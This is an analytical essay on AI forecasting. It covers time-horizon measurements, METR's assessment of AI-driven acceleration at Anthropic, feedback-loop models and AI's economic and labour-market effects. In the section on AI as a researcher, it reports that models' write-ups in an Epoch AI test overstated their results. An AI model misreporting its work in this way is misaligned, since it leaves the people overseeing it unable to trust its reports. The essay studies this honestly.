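In an essay on AI task lengths published three days after OpenAI's figures, Naam argues that forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong thing. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the task lengths that OpenAI's and Google's internal models would manage on METR's test. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks the models could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours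 for the best model on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes.

Naam's 26.7 hours and METR's 27 hours are easy to confuse. METR measured its figure at 50% success, while Naam converted his from index scores and compared it with real work at 80% success. If METR's figure corresponds to about five hours at 80% success, as GPT-5's β implies, it is about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

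The gap is smaller at 50% success. On OpenAI's tasks, a curve of METR's type that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours reaches 50% at a little over two hours. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long. The curve for OpenAI's tasks is also flatter than GPT-5's was on METR's test. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third instead of 43%, so length is a poorer guide to which real tasks an agent will fail. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found something similar across a wide range of economically useful tasks. They also cite an earlier attempt by METR that found little connection between how long video-understanding tasks take people and how well AI does on them. Where that connection is weak, knowing that an agent has a two-hour time horizon is little help in judging what it can be trusted to do.

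Critics have several explanations for why the gap could exist even if AI is as capable as the tests suggest. In an addendum, Naam himself discusses whether the index is the right measure, whether Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals, and whether some of the delegated tasks were impossible.

Impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of what researchers delegate, because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. To succeed at 80% of all the tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. By GPT-5's β, the impossible tasks alone would make the 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter, but would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80%, however capable. The 12-fold gap at 50% is thus better evidence than Naam's larger ratios, and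 impossible tasks can't account for most of it.

The effect of task selection is harder to assess. Researchers may keep routine jobs for themselves or for simple scripts and give agents the awkward ones, which would make agents look worse than they are. They may also avoid giving agents tasks they expect them to fail, which would make agents look better. Selection probably hides some of the progress over time. OpenAI said in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, so the 46% in November probably refers to harder work than the 23% in March.

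Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would explain little of a 12-fold difference in horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, Anthropic would need to be about 13 months ahead, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the lead among American AI companies at no more than two months. Google's figures, which Naam also used, are slightly worse than OpenAI's. Anthropic could settle the point by publishing comparable data, as Naam urges.

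An hour on METR's test may also represent less work than an hour at OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher who estimates that a task will take three hours already knows the code, which colleagues to ask and which experiments failed last month. An engineer seeing the same task for the first time might need two days, and METR's engineers are closer to that position. If so, part of the gap comes from measuring hours differently. But employers care about how long work takes people who know their jobs, so this difference gives them no reason to prefer METR's figure.

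### Whether real work is improving as fast

A ten-year forecast depends more on the rate of improvement than on today's gap. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

OpenAI's other figures, however, suggest a rate of progress close to METR's. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven or eight months, nearly tripling the odds of success. That is equivalent to the time horizon doubling about twice if one uses GPT-5's β, or about two and a half times if one uses the flatter curve for delegated tasks. Both imply a doubling every three to four months.

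Both observations could be correct. Agents may have become much better at tasks of a few hours while still failing a persistent fraction of easy ones, as would happen if some tasks were impossible or poorly described. Four months is also a short time to measure a trend, and the mix of tasks was changing. The evidence doesn't yet show that performance on real work is improving more slowly than test results, except perhaps in reliability.

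The table shows when an agent would reach a working year of 2,000 hours from each starting point if the doubling time stayed constant.

| Starting point in late 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's test, 50% success) | September 2028 | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's tasks, 50%) | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Autumn 2036 |
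| 12 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80%) | Late 2030 | Mid-2034 | Early 2040 |

Using real work instead of test results delays the projected date by one to two years at the current pace, and by two to four if horizons double every seven months. Doubling every seven months is about half the current pace, near the lower end of what slower growth in computing power would allow on the middle path, before counting any help from AI. Naam's evidence therefore weighs heavily against forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, but much less against the claim that agents will handle very long software projects by 2036. In the table, agents miss that deadline only with both the lowest starting point and the slowest growth.

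### Work without a checkable answer

The table covers software and AI research. Epoch AI's evidence that AI progress has sped up also comes mostly from programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up in fields where answers are harder to check.

METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed, but models have improved somewhat at designing them. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were clearly below it. This progress can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows how far "borderline" is from "excellent". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

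*TasteVal* (2026) tried to measure one kind of judgment, research taste, by comparing how well models and human experts choose experiments. The models' advantage has recently doubled every 1.7 to 5 months when expressed as a multiple of computing power, but only about every 14 months (95% interval 8 to 30) when expressed as a multiple of performance. Over ten years, doubling every 14 months would multiply performance by nearly 400, while doubling every 30 months, the slow end of the interval, would multiply it by 16.

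Progress on checkable tasks may still carry over to judgment. A model that can run a thousand experiments might learn which ones tend to succeed, and many decisions that look like matters of judgment depend on calculations or facts that AI can already supply. But time horizons can't show how much carries over. An agent that could complete a year-long software project might still be no better than a competent manager at deciding whether the project was worth doing.

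## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The estimate of five to seven and a half years' worth of progress by 2036 leaves out any help from AI in finding better algorithms. AI already helps to some extent, and the amount of help and whether it grows could affect the forecast more than the supply of chips.

### The feedback loop

AI researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write code to test it, run the experiment and interpret the result. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe how AI can help at each stage, and how this help could build on itself as AI finds better algorithms, which produce more capable AI that finds further improvements. Many copies of an AI can work at once, day and night, as long as a company has the computers to run them.

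This loop doesn't have to speed up. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* names two possible obstacles: new algorithms may become harder to find, and finding them may take computing power that companies can't expand as easily as software. A simple model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, covers the second obstacle:

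software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. Labour includes work by people and AI, measured by how much unaided human work would have the same effect. Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments. Doubling both labour and research compute doubles software progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

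Adding the first obstacle gives the condition for acceleration. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies labour by 2^m, and makes further improvements 2^d times as hard to find. If research compute stays fixed, each doubling changes the speed of progress by a factor of

2^(0.55m − d)

Progress therefore accelerates without more hardware only if 0.55m is greater than d. If doubling efficiency doubles the labour (m = 1), because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, progress speeds up as long as each doubling makes further improvements less than 46% harder to find. If they get 60% harder to find, progress slows by about 8% with each doubling. Better algorithms might also make each AI researcher more skilled, which would raise m. Experts disagree widely about whether 0.55m is greater than d.

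In the same model, making software progress 1.7 times as fast with fixed research compute takes 1.7^(1/0.55) = 2.6 times as much labour. If research compute doubles, it takes only 1.5 times as much. Doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole would require more than doubling the pace of software progress, because overall progress also depends on training compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, efficiency would have to improve 2.9 times as fast.

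| Speed-up | Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed if research compute is fixed | Labour needed if research compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress 1.7 times as fast | 1.7× | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| All progress 1.7 times as fast | 2.3× | 4.7× | 2.6× |
| All progress twice as fast | 2.9× | 6.9× | 3.9× |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation with slightly different numbers. She estimates that doubling the overall pace of research takes four to nine times the labour at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. She compares the tenfold increase to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't be enough, because large teams get less done per person.

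### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

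The published case for a speed-up is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimates a speed-up of about 2 times, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of internal models, which the public can't use, don't fit that interpretation.

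Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models. They cover well-specified tasks, so the result might not apply to work that needs judgment.

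METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it says the figure is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a similar account that Anthropic gave of Mythos earlier in 2026. After interviewing the people responsible, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. If METR is right, AI began contributing heavily to research less than a year ago.

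Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted evidence behind it, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said, plausibly, that this information could help other developers move faster. But METR says much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled whether the figure is right. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

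The result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### More AI labour or more experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not research compute. Tadepalli argues that research compute explains a large part of it. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they soon have more ideas than they can test, so the company has good reason to buy K times as much research compute. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in these proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration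 to AI labour, 36% to research compute, and 20% to other causes.

AI's and compute's shares are then both below half. Compute's share would be larger if Anthropic had increased research compute by more than labour. In the table's example of a 1.7-fold gain in software progress with doubled research compute, compute contributes nearly 60%. Only compute growth beyond the earlier trend counts here, because research compute was already growing before progress sped up.

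Interviews with Anthropic's staff give this argument some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher who said they are now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. Another said AI lets staff run many more experiments at once.

The argument assumes that extra research compute costs Anthropic about the same as the compute it already has. Anthropic may have to pay higher prices or take chips away from training and customers. It would then add fewer chips, and AI would account for more of the gain. But for labour's share of the joint gain to rise from 55% to 80%, the cost of another chip would have to increase about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubled. Chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, well short of that, although rents don't measure what Anthropic loses by serving fewer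 customers.

Even on Tadepalli's account, AI gave Anthropic the reason to buy the extra compute. But that account limits how long the speed-up can last, because a leading company can increase its research compute unusually fast while it is taking chips from others, and that will be much harder after about 2028. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a related loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. Revenue at the leading companies Todd tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This loop can also speed up progress, but only while there are chips to buy.

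### Anthropic's safety threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research is a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI hadn't yet sped up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

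Anthropic wrote in a securities filing at the start of November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it wasn't relying on its observations of current ones. Cotra thinks the measured pace was already enough to meet the threshold. The filing shows that Anthropic expects the loop to speed up its work greatly, but a company can meet this threshold before that happens.

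### AI as a researcher and as an assistant

AI's results are much less impressive when it does research alone. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently found. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

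Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. The sample was small, with one training method and two questions, and stronger models have appeared since.

These failures are compatible with METR's findings. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs of it. AI can still make people faster by writing code, running experiments and finding faults, but people must do the rest, which limits the speedup. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, the researcher would be five times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold figure,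 AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work.

According to OpenAI's figures from September 2026, agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours in total than people did before June. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 days for every human workday. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

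But high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck. It also notes that its computing power has grown, which helps explain the extra experiments.

People who still do the planning and often have to correct their agents seem unlikely to be seven to ten times as productive. OpenAI's figures are from the summer and describe a different company from Anthropic, but they make it more likely either that extra research compute explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration or that the true speed-up is less than twofold.

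### What trials and surveys found

How much AI helps has been difficult to measure directly. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent that worked alone on a small set of the trial's tasks. Its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

METR started a follow-up trial in August 2025, but concluded in its February 2026 update that the results were unreliable. The trial lost developers who refused to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. METR also had no reliable way to time people who ran several agents at once. It thought that AI had become more helpful since the first trial and that the new data probably understated the gain.

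Surveys are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, respondents said AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 1.3-fold gain a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people in past studies had misjudged how much AI helped them. The same month, METR concluded in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

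People also disagree about what a fourfold gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could work four times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that the actual figure at the time was about 1.55. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff have since informally estimated their gain from internal models at about twelvefold.

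Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code, but some of it may contribute nothing to research, so the increase doesn't settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's July 2026 note on researcher uplift, which discusses the increase, includes a guess that the company's overall research would double in speed once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives the same figure if research compute is fixed.

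A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task that a computer can score, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole. But it measures how much one generation of models improves on another, which the feedback loop depends on.

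### What would show that the loop sustains itself

One year of rapid progress can't show that the loop sustains itself, because a new training method could have caused a one-off speed-up. A self-sustaining loop would keep progress fast without unusual growth in hardware, which is hard to do. Suppose labour and research compute each doubled every year, and this was just enough to keep software progress steady as ideas got harder to find. If progress becomes 1.7 times as fast, ideas also get harder to find 1.7 times as fast. To maintain the new pace, labour must grow 4.8-fold a year if research compute still doubles, or 2.7-fold if compute quadruples.

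The clearest evidence would be a company that sustained twice its old pace through several more generations of models while its staff, research compute and training compute grew no faster than before. If the pace rose with each generation under those conditions, the loop would be accelerating. Anthropic's record so far covers only one year, and the public doesn't know how much research compute the company used.

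A developer could get earlier evidence by giving successive models the same compute and asking each to improve on the best training method known at the time. The loop would pass this test if later models kept making equal or larger gains in the same time or less, even though they started from better methods. Models that recover 15% of one human discovery are far from passing.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track their research headcount, how they distribute compute, how researchers spend their time, and how they split the research budget between capital and staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute. Repeated measurements from several companies would make it much easier to separate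 AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

AI's help would matter by 2036 even if the loop never accelerated. The estimate of 30-fold annual growth in effective compute is based mostly on data from before METR's speed-up. On the middle path for computing power, with half of all efficiency gains depending on compute, progress would slow to 63% of that pace. If AI made software progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be throughout the decade, progress would instead run at about 90% of that pace, or about nine years' worth in ten. That would make up for most of the slowdown in hardware.

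## Whether capable AI changes the economy quickly

If AI makes something like nine years' worth of progress in the next ten, it will be able to do far more work than it can today. Economists' models give very different predictions of what would follow. In some, output grows by 20% a year or more, while in others growth takes decades to become noticeably faster. Economists disagree mostly about whether the economy would still need people for some of its work, and how far that work would hold back the rest.

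### Why growth could become very fast

Building more machines normally brings diminishing returns, because there aren't enough people to run them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which AI and robots remove this limit by doing all the work themselves. Output is then

output = A × K + B × L

where K is the stock of machines, A is what each unit of machinery produces in a year, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. Machines can build more machines without waiting for more workers. Once they produce nearly everything, the economy grows at a yearly rate of

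s × A − d

where s is the share of output that goes into new machines and d is the share of machines that wear out.

If machines could do all the work, the economy's growth rate would depend heavily on how much each dollar of capital produced a year (A). Today a dollar of capital, together with the people who use it, produces about 40 cents a year. About 20% of output goes into new capital, and about 5% of capital wears out each year. If machines alone could match those 40 cents, growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year, not much faster than now. If each dollar of machinery produced a dollar a year, growth would be 15%. So even if machines replaced every worker, growth would be explosive only if the machines were also very productive for their cost or people saved much more.

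Automated research could raise the machines' productivity to that level. AI researchers would keep increasing productivity (A), so the growth rate would keep rising, and the extra output would pay for more machines and research.

Automating research while production still needs people has a less certain effect. Across the US economy, technology has improved by about 1% for every 3% increase in research effort. Suppose AI does the research and a 1% improvement in technology raises output, and therefore the research budget, by 1%. That extra research improves technology by only another third of a percent, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. The process would sustain itself only if each 1% of extra research improved technology by at least 1%. Trammell and Korinek report that computer chips and software have exceeded that threshold, chips by a factor of about five, though both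 may have benefited from ideas developed elsewhere.

Even a process that fades could bring a burst of discoveries. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

Scarce land and raw materials would slow growth but not necessarily stop it. In one of the models, growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines and other capital. Capital now gets about a third of income, so technical progress of 1% supports about 1.5% growth. If capital got 95% and natural resources the remaining 5%, the same progress would support 20% growth.

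In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to this reasoning, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They found none decisive, but also concluded that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour exists. That estimate is weak evidence about 2036, especially because the AI would have to replace physical work too.

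### How the remaining human work limits the gain

Suppose a building firm needs 100 hours of work for each house, 50 in the office and 50 on site. If AI makes the office work instant and the office staff retrain as builders, the firm can build twice as many houses. If AI and machines made 90 of the 100 hours instant, the firm could build ten times as many as it did originally. In both cases, improving AI at the work that is already instant can't raise output any further, because every house still needs the remaining hours.

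Those limits of twofold and tenfold apply when people need things in fixed proportions. In practice, people can partly replace what is scarce with what has become cheap, for example by using an AI tutor instead of paying for a human one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily people can do this. If σ is zero, no substitution is possible. If it is one or more, making even part of the work instant would in theory allow unlimited output.

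Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the gain when AI makes a share s of the work instant and the output of all other work stays the same:

output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This assumes displaced workers stay idle. If people initially did all the work and displaced workers move to the work that remains, an equation in Trammell and Korinek implies an exponent of 1 ÷ (1 − σ) instead.

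| Elasticity σ | Half instant, displaced workers idle | Half instant, workers move | 90% instant, displaced workers idle | 90% instant, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | No gain | 2× | No gain | 10× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 2.7× | 2.7× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× | 10× | 100× |
| 0.75 | 8× | 16× | 1,000× | 10,000× |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP and estimate that making all of it instant would raise output by only 18%. In the same model, output would rise by about 48% if the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well. Much of the gain therefore depends on whether programmers and accountants can become nurses and electricians.

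Even these limited gains could bring fast growth for a while. Spread over ten years, a gain of 18% adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, and a gain of 48% adds about 4. Bottlenecks limit the total gain, but its speed depends on how quickly AI takes over the work.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. When machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. But growth in that version starts at 4.2% a year, well above actual US growth.

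### The assumption that decides between the models

The models differ in the long run because of one assumption, whether machines will eventually do every essential task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to speed up only once AI has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what a computer should calculate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

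A forecast for 2036 hardly depends on whether the last human tasks will disappear, which nobody can measure in advance. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything follows the same path for 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks. The next decade depends much more on how quickly AI takes over work and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

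Studies of how easily machines have replaced workers in the past mostly put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure their model needs can't be higher than that. They also point to computers, whose share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell even though computing power became vastly more abundant, which is what happens when a cheap input can't easily replace scarce ones.

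But these estimates come from machines that did a narrow range of work. Computers made arithmetic and storage cheap but could not write a contract. If AI can take on one kind of work after another, the number of tasks it still can't do matters more than how well its output replaces other work. Jones and Tonetti's figures for how much work machines have taken over are also weak, because they came from asking ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

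### How many people and firms use AI

More than a billion people use AI, but most of them use it lightly. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 53% of US employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% used it often. In France, more than two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, according to Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*. Most of these firms use general-purpose tools, mainly for support work such as administration and sales.

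According to LEAP, AI assisted with 4.1% of US work hours in 2024 and 5.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds of AI assisting with a given hour rose by about 41% in roughly a year. At that rate, AI would assist with about a quarter of work hours by the end of 2030 and half by early 2034. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but this simple extrapolation gives a higher share for 2030 than the 18% LEAP's median expert expects.

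Revenue shows what customers will pay for. According to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, equal to about 0.3% of US GDP, although some of their customers are abroad. It would have to grow about tenfold to match the share of income that American businesses pay for computers. That would take about a year and a half at the 4.7-fold annual growth that leading AI companies had in 2025, or until late 2029 if revenue only doubled each year. Growth slowed at both companies in the second half of 2026, which makes the faster path less likely.

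### AI's spread compared with earlier technologies

AI has spread faster than computers did, but the difference is smaller if one counts only regular users. US government surveys found that about a quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and about half did in 1997. About two in five used the internet or email at work in 2001, eight years after the first popular web browser came out. ChatGPT was less than four years old when PwC ran its survey.

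| Technology | Share of US workers using it | Years since a mass-market product appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | About 25% | 3 |
| Computers | About 50% | 16 |
| Internet | About 40% | 8 |
| AI, often | 32% | Under 4 |
| AI, at least a few times a year | 53% | Under 4 |

Computers probably reached 32% of workers about six years after IBM's launch, so AI has spread at least 1.5 times as fast, or about four times as fast on the looser definition. Many computer users in 1984 worked at terminals connected to older, larger machines, so the personal computer itself spread more slowly than these figures imply.

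Factories adopted electricity machine by machine, so its adoption needs a different measure. According to Paul David, electric motors supplied slightly under 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 17 years after Edison's first central power station. They supplied about half by 1919. AI-assisted work passed 5% of work hours about three years after ChatGPT appeared. This comparison overstates how fast AI has spread relative to electricity, because an hour counts as AI-assisted however little AI contributed to it.

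The early lead doesn't show that the later stages will go as quickly. For AI use to grow from 5% of work hours to half, firms will have to reorganise work around AI, a stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow. If that stage took as long as it did for electric motors, AI use would reach half of work hours in about 2045.

### Young people and hiring

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that were continuously in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022.

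Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

Firms are hiring fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, but haven't dismissed more of them. The fall in employment is concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

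Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. They checked several other explanations by adjusting for each one and then comparing employment growth in the occupations most and least exposed to AI.

| Adjustment | How far growth in the most exposed jobs trails (ages 22–25) |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
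| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education explains about half. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need degrees, so a general slump in graduate hiring could look like an effect of AI. But if AI is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. There is a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence against a slump limited to graduates. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19 points behind to 3 points ahead, which is consistent with a large effect or none. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

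The 19% figure may overstate the number of jobs lost. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer becomes an electrician, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, so the same person is counted twice in the gap. Since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, the gap amounts to only about 1% of the jobs in the sample.

Evidence from Europe is similar. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022, French firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer permanent contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms do.

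A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues describe, is the strongest reason for doubt. It found the same decline among young workers, but the decline wasn't linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Something else may have caused it, or firms may be hiring less because they expect AI to do the work later.

### The missing office jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The two organisations blame slow hiring more than layoffs, and name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible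 causes.

The size of the shortfall depends on the years used to calculate the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and found twice as many jobs missing.

Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so AI can't have started the decline. But AI may be prolonging it, since interest rates peaked long ago and the shortfall remains.

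Employers' reports suggest that AI has had a limited effect on employment so far. Rike and Buchanan cite a McKinsey survey in which 14% of respondents said AI had reduced their company's workforce, and two-thirds reported little or no change. A year earlier, 32% expected a reduction within 12 months.

### Productivity

Productivity data are even harder to interpret. French firms told the Banque de France that AI's effects were still limited, but they expect larger productivity gains and a moderate fall in employment over the next three years.

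Federal Reserve staff found only a small effect from AI in the United States, but Levanon thinks a larger one may already be visible. White-collar industries produce over 40% of US GDP with about 20% of the country's workers, and their output has kept growing while their employment has shrunk. He argues that these industries are now the main source of the recent surge in US productivity.

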